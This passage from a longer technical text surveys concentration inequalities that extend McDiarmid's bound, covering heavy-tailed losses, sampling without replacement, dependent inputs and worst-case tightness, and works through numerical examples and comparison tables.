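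This loss is well behaved. It has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the average of 1,000 such losses falls more than 0.051 below the risk only 5% of the time. Other unbounded losses are worse. If one van's satellite receiver reports a position 1,000 kilometres away, that loss is a million and adds 1,000 to the average of 1,000 losses.

If we cap the loss, as with the delivery times earlier, the bound covers only the capped loss, whose risk can be much lower than the true risk. We could instead leave the loss uncapped and replace the worst-case condition with an assumption about how likely large values are.

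### Differences bounded on most samples

The van's loss is almost never above 12, so the average has small difference constants on nearly all samples. Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, shows how to use this. Let G be a set of samples, p the probability that the sample falls outside G, and m the expected value of f given that the sample is in G. For any two samples in G, the values of f must differ by at most the sum of the constants c_i over the positions where the samples differ. Then, for t ≥ pΣc_i,

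P(f − m ≥ t) ≤ p + exp(−2(t − pΣc_i)² / Σc_i²)

f may take any values outside G, so the bound measures the deviation from m and not from E f. In Combes's example, f is 2^n if n fair coins all land tails, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, but f is almost always 0.

Knowing that the sample is in G can make the inputs dependent, so we can't apply McDiarmid's inequality directly to the samples in G. Combes instead defines a function g on all samples, where g(x) is the smallest value of f(y) + d(x, y) over all y in G, and d(x, y) is the sum of the c_i over the positions where x and y differ. This function equals f on G and satisfies the bounded-differences condition everywhere, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it. Its mean is at most m + pΣc_i, which explains the correction to t.

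For the van, let G be the set of samples with no loss above 12.7. Then p is about 0.003 and every c_i is 0.0127. At δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.54, about ten times the true value, and changing the cap hardly improves it. The bound treats each loss as if it were equally likely to be 0 or 12.7.

Warnke (2012), in *On the method of typical bounded differences*, keeps the deviation from E f but needs a finite limit on the worst change as well. Suppose that replacing input i changes f by at most c_i when the original sample is in G, and by at most d_i otherwise. For any numbers θ_i between 0 and 1, there is a bad event B with probability at most pΣ(1/θ_i), and

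P(f − E f ≥ t and B does not happen) ≤ exp(−t² / (2Σ(c_i + θ_i(d_i − c_i))²))

If p is tiny, we can choose small θ_i, so the worst changes d_i hardly affect the bound. In a talk of the same title, Warnke warns that adding p to the usual bound is wrong in general.

Warnke's example is the number of triangles in a random graph. With 1,000 points and each pair joined with probability 0.1, the expected number is about 166,000. One connection usually completes about 10 triangles but could complete 998, and with that difference constant McDiarmid's margin is about 960,000. Let G contain the graphs in which no two points have more than 46 neighbours in common, and let every θ_i be 1/1,000. The bad event then has probability below 0.01, and the 95% margin falls to about 46,000. (For inputs with only two possible values, Warnke's exponent is four times as large, and this figure uses that.)

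### Inputs with light tails

Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, lets the change in f depend on how far apart the old and new inputs are. Replacing x by x′ in position i may change f by at most ρ_i(x, x′), where ρ_i is a distance. To measure how large this distance typically is, draw two independent values of input i and give the distance between them a random sign. The sub-Gaussian diameter Δ_i is the smallest number for which the expected exponential of λ times this signed distance is at most exp(λ²Δ_i²/2) for every λ. Then

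P(|f − E f| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2ΣΔ_i²))

The proof again reveals the inputs one at a time, but it uses the definition of Δ_i in place of Hoeffding's lemma. The diameter never exceeds the largest possible distance, and it can be finite when that distance is infinite. The diameter of a standard normal input is √2, so the average of n such inputs deviates from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/4). The Chernoff method applied directly to the normal distribution gives 2 exp(−nt²/2). When the distances are bounded, Kontorovich's exponent can be a quarter of McDiarmid's.

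The van's loss does not qualify, because its Δ_i is infinite. If X is the signed difference between two independent exponential losses, the expectation of e^{λX} is infinite for λ ≥ 1. The unsquared distance would qualify, but squaring it makes the tail too heavy.

Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, cover this case. Hold every input except number k fixed, and subtract from f its average over input k. The sub-exponential norm of what remains is the largest value of its q-th moment norm divided by q, over all q ≥ 1. It is finite when the probability of large values falls at least exponentially, and the square of any sub-Gaussian variable has this property. Let s_k be the largest such norm for any values of the other inputs, and s_max the largest of the s_k. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

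P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (4e²Σs_k² + 2e·s_max·t))

The exponent grows like t² for small deviations, as in McDiarmid's inequality, but only like t for large ones. For the average of the van's losses, every s_k is 2/(en), so the bound is exp(−nt²/(16 + 4t)) and the margin is 0.23. Another of their theorems replaces part of the norm with a fourth moment and reduces the margin to 0.15.

The same method extends the bound for a whole class of predictors. If no loss in the class changes by more than L times the distance between two examples, the term that goes with the Rademacher complexity is

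16eL·s · sqrt(ln(1/δ) / n)

where s is the sub-exponential norm of the length of an example and n is at least ln(1/δ). The constant 16e is about 43, so the theorem gives the right rate but seldom a useful number for a small sample.

*A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* covers training that reuses each sample with fresh noise. For example, some image generators learn to remove random noise from pictures, and training can combine each of n pictures with m different draws of noise. If replacing a picture changes the average loss by at most c/n, and replacing one draw of noise changes it by at most c′/(nm), the squares of these limits, summed over all pictures and draws, total c²/n + c′²/(nm). Using more draws per picture shrinks only the second term. When pictures and noise are both unbounded, however, neither change has a fixed limit, and the effect of one draw of noise depends on the picture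 it goes with. The theorem handles this by revealing each picture just before its own noise and letting the limit on the noise's effect depend on that picture. For large m, the bound approaches the one for a loss averaged over all possible noise. When the differences are bounded, its constants are worse than McDiarmid's.

### Finite moments only

Some losses have no finite expected exponential at all. Suppose we know only that the q-th moment is finite for some q > 2. In *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces*, σ² is the sum over the inputs of the largest variance that f can have when only that input is random, and C^q is the same sum for the q-th moment of the deviation from the mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

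|f − E f| ≤ σ sqrt(2 ln(2/δ)) + K C (2/δ)^(1/q)

where K depends only on q and is about 2.66 for q = 4. For the van's losses with q = 4 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.086 and 0.065. At a failure probability of one in a million they are 0.17 and 0.97. For an average of n losses, the second term shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample grows, so it matters mainly when δ is small.

Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, prove a bound with the same two parts, and another for moments of order between 1 and 2. They also show why the polynomial part is necessary. If f has a single input and the change from replacing it follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, every moment of the change below the second is finite. But the probability of a change above z falls only like 1/z², so no exponential bound can hold.

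They apply their bounds to algorithmic stability. Replacing one training example may change the learned predictor's loss by up to βH, where H is a random quantity with finite moments. Their bound on the generalization gap vanishes as the sample grows only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for bounded losses has the same requirement. Kontorovich had earlier proved a stability bound for unbounded losses under the sub-Gaussian condition.

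### A one-sided bound for non-negative losses

An upper bound on the risk has to guard against only one kind of error, an empirical risk that is too low. Losses are usually non-negative, so no single loss can pull the average far down. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, turn this into a general theorem. For a predictor fixed in advance with loss L ≥ 0 and a finite second moment E L², it gives

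P(risk − emp ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2 E L²))

In this case the proof is short. For every u ≥ 0, exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2. Setting u = λL and taking expected values gives

E exp(−λL) ≤ 1 − λ·risk + λ² E L²/2 ≤ exp(−λ·risk + λ² E L²/2)

so the expected value of exp(λ(risk − L)) is at most exp(λ² E L²/2). This takes the place of Hoeffding's lemma. The Chernoff method with λ = t/E L² completes the proof. Large losses do no harm because exp(−λL) is close to 0 for them.

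For the van, E L² is 2. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05,

t = sqrt(2 · 2 · ln 20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.11

which is about twice the true margin. Part of the excess comes from using the second moment, 2, where the variance is only 1, and the rest from Markov's inequality. When the variance is finite, Bernstein's inequality gives a better margin for an average, 0.078, because its proof needs an upper limit only on the risk minus the loss, and that difference is never more than the risk.

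The table compares the limits on the van's risk minus its empirical risk for 1,000 forecasts:

| Bound | What it uses | δ = 0.05 | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combes | A cap that losses rarely exceed | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Sub-exponential norm | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Maurer and Pontil | The same norm and the fourth moment | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* | Variance and fourth moment | 0.15 | 1.1 |
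| Chebyshev | Variance | 0.14 | 32 |
| Eshima and colleagues | Non-negative losses, second moment | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Bernstein | Non-negative losses, variance and risk | 0.078 | 0.17 |
| Exact value | The whole distribution | 0.051 | 0.14 |

The van's risk is 1 and its empirical risk can't be negative, so a limit above 1 is useless.

All these margins depend on moments or norms that we would not know in practice. We can avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the shape of the distribution. If the losses are exponentially distributed, for example, E L² is twice the square of the risk. The margin is then 0.109 times the risk, so the risk is at most 1.12 times the empirical risk, whatever the scale of the losses.

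The theorem also holds when the variance is infinite. If E L^q is finite for some q between 1 and 2, the margin is

(E L^q)^(1/q) · ((q/(q − 1)) ln(1/δ) / n)^((q−1)/q)

A loss that exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x ≥ 1 has risk 3 and infinite variance. At δ = 0.05, the best choices of q give a margin of 1.7 for 1,000 examples and 0.26 for a million. Eshima and colleagues credit the bound for averages to Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, and their theorem gives the same bound with the same constants.

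Their own contribution is the extension to functions that are not averages. Let D_k be the amount by which f could still rise if we changed only input k, and let V be the largest possible value of the sum of the E_k D_k², where E_k averages over input k alone. Then

P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2V))

If f satisfies the bounded-differences condition, V is at most Σc_k², which gives Azuma's exponent, a quarter of McDiarmid's. Revealing the inputs one at a time would prove a weaker bound, with the sum of the maxima of E_k D_k² instead of the maximum of their sum. To get the maximum of the sum, Eshima and colleagues compute ln E exp(λ(f − E f)) with only one input random and the others fixed, once for each of the n inputs. They prove that the logarithm with all inputs random is at most the largest possible value of the sum of these n quantities. The logarithm equals that sum when f is a sum of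 independent terms.

The result is useful for the largest gap over a class. Suppose we replace example k with one on which every loss is 0, and let h* be the predictor with the largest gap after the replacement. The choice of h* depends only on the other examples, and putting example k back lowers the gap of h* by its loss on that example divided by n. So D_k is at most this loss divided by n, and with M the largest second moment of any loss in the class, every predictor in it satisfies

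risk(h) ≤ emp(h) + 2 Rad + sqrt(2M ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For zero-one losses, if no predictor in the class has a risk above 1%, the last term is 0.0024 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.012 from McDiarmid's inequality and 0.003 from the Talagrand–Bousquet inequality in the earlier example. If M is 1, it is twice McDiarmid's.

### Why the other tail stays heavy

The empirical risk can still be too high when losses are non-negative. One loss of about nt is enough to raise the average by t, and losses have no upper limit. For the loss with infinite variance and n = 1,000, the average exceeds the risk by 10 if any one loss is above roughly 10,000, which has probability about 0.001. For an excess of 100, the probability is about 0.00003. Each tenfold increase in the excess divides the probability by about 32, so it falls far more slowly than it would under any exponential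 decay. For the van, a loss above 1,000t has probability e^(−1,000t), so this problem doesn't arise.

An upper bound on the risk needs only the light tail. The heavy tail matters when we show that the predictor with the lowest empirical risk is nearly as good as the best in the class, because the best predictor might have had one extreme loss in the sample. A common remedy is the median of means, which splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme loss then distorts only one block's average.

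### Sampling without replacement

Suppose an archive holds N labelled emails, and we test a finished filter on n of them, drawn without replacement. The draws are dependent because each one removes an email from the archive. We want to estimate the filter's average loss over the archive, which takes the place of the risk.

McDiarmid's proof uses independence only to show that, given the earlier draws, the conditional expectation of f stays within an interval of length c_i as draw i varies. In *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour (2009) assume this directly for draws without replacement, where draw i varies over the remaining items. The two-sided bound 2 exp(−2t²/Σc_i²) then holds with the same constant as in the independent case. They needed it for random signals whose nonzero entries occupy distinct positions.

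The condition holds for any function that ignores the order of the sample and changes by at most c when we replace one item. Compare drawing email u at step i with drawing email v instead. Pair every way of completing the first sample with the same completion of the second, except that u takes the place of v if v turns up later. If it does, both samples contain the same emails and f is equal on them. Otherwise they differ in one email, and f differs by at most c. The second case has probability (N − n)/(N − i), so

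c_i = c(N − n)/(N − i)

which is never more than c. The squares add up to approximately nc²(1 − n/N), and the margin shrinks by a factor of sqrt(1 − n/N). Testing on 5,000 of 10,000 emails gives ±0.0136 at δ = 0.05, compared with ±0.0192 for independent draws. If we test on the whole archive, the margin is 0. The same argument covers the largest gap over a class, which also ignores the order of the sample.

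Lei and colleagues extend their heavy-tailed bounds to this kind of sampling. They study transductive learning, in which, before training, a program receives the inputs it will have to label. The training set is a random part of a fixed collection and the test set is the rest, so the basic change is to swap one training example with one test example.

### Inputs that depend on their neighbours

Dependence between inputs usually widens the margin. Suppose 1,000 emails come from 200 independent threads of five, and emails within a thread may depend on each other in any way. If we treat each thread as one input, we have 200 inputs, each with a difference constant of 5/1,000. The margin for a finished filter at δ = 0.05 then grows by a factor of √5, from 0.043 to 0.096. This is the margin for 200 independent emails, and we have only 200 different emails if those in each thread are copies.

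In a Markov chain, each input depends on the previous one. Suppose each email copies the one before it with probability a, and is otherwise a fresh draw. To see how far the forecast can move at step i, compare two possible values of email i and let both sequences continue with the same copying decisions and the same fresh draws. The sequences differ until the first fresh draw and agree from then on. The expected number of positions where they differ is at most

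1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a)

so the forecast moves within an interval of length c/(1 − a), where c is the difference constant of f. The rest of McDiarmid's proof is unchanged, and the bound becomes

P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2(1 − a)²t² / (nc²))

For a = 0 this is the usual inequality. For a = 0.9 the margin is ten times as wide, ±0.43 for 1,000 emails, and reducing it to ±0.043 would take 100,000 emails. The bound overstates the effect of dependence, since the normal approximation gives ±0.135 for 1,000 emails when the risk is 1/2. As a approaches 1 the bound must become vacuous, because at a = 1 all the emails are copies of the first.

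*Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* describes such results in a common form. A collection of inputs satisfies a Gaussian concentration bound with constant C if, for every f that depends on finitely many of them,

ln E exp(f − E f) ≤ (C/2) Σc_i²

The Chernoff method then gives the tail bound exp(−t²/(2CΣc_i²)), where C is 1/4 for independent inputs and 1/(4(1 − a)²) for the chain above. Other researchers have proved bounds of this form for Markov chains, for processes whose distant values are nearly independent, and for grids in which each site influences its neighbours, such as models of magnets.

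On a grid, if neighbours influence each other weakly enough, the same constant can work for any number of sites. If the influence is strong, there may be no constant that works for every size. In a standard model of a magnet below its critical temperature, most atoms point the same way, up or down with equal probability. The average direction then stays far from its mean of 0 however large the magnet is, much like the average of the copied coins.

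The paper also proves an equivalent condition on C. For any finite part of the grid and any other distribution on it, it must be possible to jointly draw one configuration from each distribution so that the squared probabilities of disagreement at the individual sites add up to at most 2C times the relative entropy between the distributions. This turns a question about every function f into one about distributions, but it doesn't give the value of C. Anyone who applies the bound to real data has to assume a value or estimate it with some error.

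## How close the bound comes to the best possible

A fair test of McDiarmid's inequality compares it with the best possible bound based on the same information, the difference constants c_1, …, c_n and the distance t. That bound, which we call the worst case, is the largest value that P(f − E f ≥ t) can take over all functions f with these difference constants and all distributions of the independent inputs. No smaller bound holds for all such functions and distributions.

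In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2018), Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues calculated the worst case exactly for up to three inputs. They wanted to certify engineered systems for which engineers may know how much each input can change the output but not how the inputs are distributed.

### One input and two inputs

For a single input with difference constant c, the worst case is

1 − t/c

when t is between 0 and c, and 0 beyond that. To see why, let p be the probability that f is at least E f + t. All values of f lie within c of each other, so the remaining values are at least E f + t − c. The mean is therefore at least E f + t − (1 − p)c. Since the mean is E f, (1 − p)c must be at least t. A variable that equals c with probability 1 − t/c and 0 otherwise attains the limit. At t = c/2 this variable is a fair coin, and it exceeds its mean by c/2 with probability 0.50. McDiarmid's bound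 is 0.61.

For two inputs with c_1 ≥ c_2, the worst case is

(c_1 + c_2 − t)² / (4c_1c_2) when c_1 − c_2 ≤ t ≤ c_1 + c_2

and 1 − t/c_1 when t is smaller than c_1 − c_2. If both constants equal c and t = c, this gives 0.25, against 0.37 from McDiarmid's inequality. Two fair coins worth c each attain it, because their total has mean c and exceeds it by c only when both land heads.

The smaller constant does not appear in the formula for small t. With c_1 = 3, c_2 = 1 and t = 2, the worst-case probability is 1/3. Removing the second input leaves it at 1/3 but lowers McDiarmid's bound from 0.45 to 0.41.

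Owhadi and colleagues found the same effect in their main example, in which a small steel ball hits a steel plate. The area of the hole depends on the plate's thickness, the ball's speed and the angle of impact. According to a formula fitted to 56 shots, these can change the area by up to 8.86, 7.20 and 4.17 square millimetres respectively. If the expected area is at least 5.5 square millimetres, McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability that the ball makes no hole to 66.4%. The highest probability possible under the same assumptions is 43.7%, and it would be the same if the angle had no influence.

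### Why two values per input are enough

The worst case ranges over every possible distribution, which looks like an impossible search. Owhadi and colleagues reduce it to a small one.

We shift f so that its mean is 0 and fix the distributions of all inputs except one. For each value x of the free input, let a(x) be the probability that f reaches t and b(x) the expected value of f, both given that the free input equals x. We plot the point (b(x), a(x)) for each x. Each distribution of the free input gives a weighted average of these points, and we want the highest average with horizontal coordinate 0. The averages fill a convex region, and the highest one lies on its upper edge, on a line segment between two of the points. So some distribution on two values makes the probability that f reaches t at least as large as any other distribution that keeps the mean at 0 does. Repeating this for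 each input leaves n inputs with two values each, which we can call low and high.

The function now matters only at 2^n combinations of low and high. We mark the combinations where f reaches t. Lowering f at all the others reduces its mean, which allows a higher probability of reaching t. The difference constants c_i limit how far we can lower it. At each combination, the lowest permitted value is t minus the smallest sum of c_i over coordinates that we can switch to get a marked combination. The remaining choices are the marked set and the n probabilities.

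With two inputs it is enough to mark the combination in which both are high. The function is then a sum in which input i contributes c_i when it is high and 0 when it is low. Let p_i be the probability that input i is high. The marked value is t above the mean when

c_1p_1 + c_2p_2 = c_1 + c_2 − t

and we want p_1p_2 to be as large as possible. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so c_1p_1 and c_2p_2 are both (c_1 + c_2 − t)/2. Multiplying them gives the formula. It needs p_2 ≤ 1, which is the condition t ≥ c_1 − c_2. For smaller t, the second input is always high and contributes no randomness.

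With three inputs, the function most likely to exceed its mean by t is not always a sum. Suppose all three constants equal c and t = c/2. A sum exceeds its mean by at least t with probability at most 0.579. A function that counts the high inputs but stops at two reaches 0.586, because the cap lowers the mean without changing the chance of reaching two. The largest possible probability under McDiarmid's conditions can therefore be higher than under Hoeffding's. The difference is small compared with the gap to McDiarmid's bound, which is 0.846.

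For four or more inputs, Owhadi and colleagues have a formula only for large t. They conjecture that marking the combinations with at least q high inputs, for some q, is always enough. Harrison (2026), in *On Sharpest Tail Bounds for Functions of Tail Bounded Random Variables*, studies a more general problem that starts from limits on the tails of the inputs. He finds that the exact answer rarely has a closed form.

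### Many inputs with equal constants

To see how fast the worst-case probability shrinks as n grows, let every c_i be 1 and write t = nx, so that x is the deviation as a fraction of n, the most that f could change. McDiarmid's bound is then exp(−n · 2x²). Rio's *On McDiarmid's concentration inequality* (2013) replaces 2x² with a larger rate R(x).

The improvement comes from Hoeffding's lemma. Given the past, each step of the forecast lies in an interval of length 1 that contains 0. If 0 lies a fraction r of the way along the interval, the straight-line bound on the exponential gives

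E exp(λD) ≤ exp(−λr) · (1 − r + r exp(λ))

Hoeffding's lemma replaces the right-hand side with exp(λ²/8), which is larger for every r. Rio takes the exact maximum over r instead. Its logarithm is λ²/8 − λ⁴/576 plus smaller terms, and the Chernoff method turns this into

R(x) ≥ 2x² + 4x⁴/9

The two sides agree up to terms of order x⁶. Rio also proves that R(x) is at least (2x − x²) ln(1/(1 − x)), which grows without limit as x approaches 1. This matches the true probability at x = 1, which is zero because f can never exceed its mean by n. McDiarmid's bound there is still exp(−2n).

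For 100 inputs and t = 10, Rio's rate lowers the bound only from 0.1353 to 0.1347. It helps much more when t is close to n. For 10 inputs and t = 9, McDiarmid's bound is 9 × 10⁻⁸ and Rio's is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact worst case, from the formula for large t, is 10⁻¹⁰. Ten coins that each land heads with probability 0.1 attain it, because all ten land heads with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

Biased coins also show that Rio's rate is the best possible. Rio proves that R(x) is the smallest value of the relative entropy KL(r + x‖r) over all r. If n independent coins each land heads with probability r, the probability that the share of heads exceeds r by at least x is exp(−n KL(r + x‖r)), up to a polynomial factor in n. At the r that minimizes the relative entropy, which is about 1/2 − x/3 when x is small, this probability therefore shrinks at exactly Rio's rate.

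As x approaches 0, R(x)/x² approaches 2, so the 2 in McDiarmid's exponent cannot be raised. If it were 2.1, the bound on the probability of 11,000 or more heads in 20,000 fair coin flips would be e^(−105), which is less than the true probability of about e^(−103.6).

Rio's rate can replace McDiarmid's wherever a proof reveals inputs one at a time and each step lies in a short interval. *Deviation inequalities for contractive infinite memory processes* (2024), for example, uses it for random sequences in which each value depends on the whole past.

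### The factor in front of the exponential

A bound with the optimal rate can still be several times too large. The probability of at least 60 heads in 100 fair coin flips is 0.028, and McDiarmid's bound is 0.135. Even the relative-entropy bound, which uses the exact distribution of the coins, gives 0.134. Both bounds are too large because their proofs apply Markov's inequality to an exponential function.

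*On normal domination of (super)martingales* (Pinelis, 2018) attributes the loss to the exponential functions being too small a class, and uses other functions. For a number u below t, take the function that is 0 for y up to u and (y − u)⁵ above u. Unlike an exponential, it adds nothing to the expected value for outcomes below u. Pinelis proves that its expected value at y = f − E f is at most its expected value when y is normal with mean 0 and variance Σc_i²/4. Markov's inequality then gives a bound for each u, and we can choose the smallest. For 100 inputs and t = 10, the best u is about −1.2 and the bound is 0.098.

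A simpler consequence is

P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ 5.70 · P(Z ≥ 2t/√(Σc_i²))

where Z is a standard normal variable. Bentkus had proved a bound of this kind earlier with 435 in place of 5.70. The new bound has the right shape for large deviations, since the normal tail includes the divisor that the exponential lacks. However, because of the factor 5.70, it beats McDiarmid's bound only when 2t/√(Σc_i²) is at least about 1.89.

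Bentkus compares sums directly with coins. If independent numbers lie between 0 and 1 and their means average p, the probability that their sum is at least k, for a whole number k, is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the same probability for n coins that land heads with probability p. These are the results for 100 inputs:

| Bound | Valid for | Excess of 10 | Excess of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | Any f with every c_i = 1 | 0.135 | 0.0111 |
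| Rio | The same | 0.135 | 0.0109 |
| Pinelis, 5.70 times the normal tail | The same | 0.130 | 0.0077 |
| Pinelis, best u | The same | 0.098 | 0.0065 |
| Bentkus | Sums of numbers in [0, 1] with average mean 1/2 | 0.077 | 0.0048 |
| Exact value | 100 fair coins | 0.028 | 0.0018 |

Bentkus's theorem also covers martingales whose steps stay within fixed intervals, and for these the constant cannot be less than 2. For example, a gambler who bets on fair coins and stops on reaching a target is about twice as likely to finish at or above it as one who plays every round. This example doesn't rule out a constant closer to 1 in McDiarmid's setting. Changing one early coin can change when the gambler stops, so the final balance doesn't satisfy the bounded-differences condition with small constants.

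If the conjecture of Owhadi and colleagues holds, and the worst inputs are equally biased coins, the worst-case probability for 100 inputs and an excess of 10 is about 0.029. That is barely above the value for fair coins and less than a third of Pinelis's bound of 0.098, so there would still be room to improve his bound.

### What makes the bound tight

McDiarmid's bound is close to the true probability for a sum of equally weighted fair coin flips because four conditions hold: (1) the difference constants c_i are of comparable size, (2) each input changes f by nearly c_i at close to even odds, (3) the effects of the inputs add up, and (4) the deviation is moderate, meaning a few multiples of √(Σc_i²)/2 but far less than Σc_i. When a condition fails, the bound can exceed the true probability by many orders of magnitude.

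For the size of the constants, Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, defines an effective number of inputs:

n_eff = (Σc_i)² / Σc_i²

n_eff equals n when all the constants are the same and is close to 1 when one of them dominates. If the mean of f lies midway between its smallest and largest values, f is never further from its mean than half its range. McDiarmid's margin is then smaller than half the range only if n_eff exceeds 2 ln(1/δ), which is 6.0 at δ = 0.05 and 10.6 at δ = 0.005. The steel-ball example has an n_eff of 2.8, and Wallstrom often found values of only three or four in computer models of complex systems. In such cases the range alone gives a better guarantee.

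Rio has an example with 100 inputs in which one constant is 49 and the other 99 are 1. Their squares sum to 2,500, and n_eff is 8.8. For t = 75, McDiarmid's bound is exp(−4.5), or 0.011, while a second theorem of Rio's gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

A short argument explains most of the difference. The large input can raise the forecast by at most 49, so the ninety-nine small ones have to add at least 26. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the small inputs alone bounds the probability by exp(−2 · 26²/99), which is about 10⁻⁶. Rio's bound is smaller still because the large input can raise the forecast by nearly 49 only if it rarely does so. If the inputs are coins, with the large one landing heads 1% of the time and the others fair, the probability is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a sixtieth of Rio's bound.

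McDiarmid's inequality treats the large input as if it had a bell-curve tail, which would allow it to move f by more than 49. The error is much smaller in the margin at an ordinary failure probability. At δ = 0.011, where McDiarmid's margin is 75, Rio gets 62 by splitting the inputs into two groups and replacing the constants in each group by their average, which loosens the bound slightly. For weighted sums, *Extensions of the Hoeffding-Azuma inequalities* (Rio, 2013) replaces √(Σc_i²) by (Σc_i^p)^(1/p), with p between 1 and 2, and raises the exponent on t to match. In the same example, this lowers the bound on the failure probability from 0.011 to about 0.003.

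McDiarmid's bound can be very loose when the effects of changing each variable do not add up. An example is the maximum of 100 independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. If 99 of the numbers are 0, changing the other from 0 to 1 changes the maximum by 1, so every c_i is 1. McDiarmid's margin at δ = 0.05 is then 12.2, although the maximum always lies between 0 and 1. The maximum is above 0.97 in more than 95% of samples. Its standard deviation is about 0.01, while the variance bound from the proof allows a standard deviation of up to 5.

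The constants are so large because they cover samples that practically never occur. In a typical sample, 99 of the 100 numbers have no effect on the maximum, and replacing the largest one usually changes it very little. The martingale form of the theorem permits using the true interval lengths of the forecast instead. The interval for input k has length at most 1/(101 − k), so the squares add up to at most about 1.6 instead of 100, but the margin is still 1.6, which is useless. In Wallstrom's example, the product of n numbers between 0 and 1, the constants sum to n but the range is only 1. A sum has no such gap, because its range equals the sum of its constants.

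The bound is looser when the odds are uneven, as it was for predictors that are rarely wrong. Suppose 20 coins each land heads with probability 0.1. McDiarmid's bound on the probability of at least 10 heads is 0.0017, while the true probability is 7 × 10⁻⁶. Replacing the 1/8 in Hoeffding's lemma with the best constant for this bias lowers the bound to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

In *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026) reduce that to about 7 × 10⁻⁵ using Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, with relative entropy as a limiting case. Their method works for sums, but they show that the inequality behind it fails for general functions. For coins, the result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the relative-entropy bound gives a smaller value, 4 × 10⁻⁵, and a computer can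 calculate the exact probability.

For the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, McDiarmid's bound on the probability of a deviation becomes less accurate as the deviation grows, but the margin it gives becomes more accurate. The bound on the probability is 3.3 times too large for an excess of at least 5 heads over the expected 50, 4.8 times for 10 and 27 times for 30. At δ = 0.05 the bound gives a margin of 12.2 heads, when 9 would be enough. At δ = one in a million it gives 26.3, when 24 would be enough. The probability falls so steeply at large deviations that an error of a factor of ten in it changes the margin only slightly.
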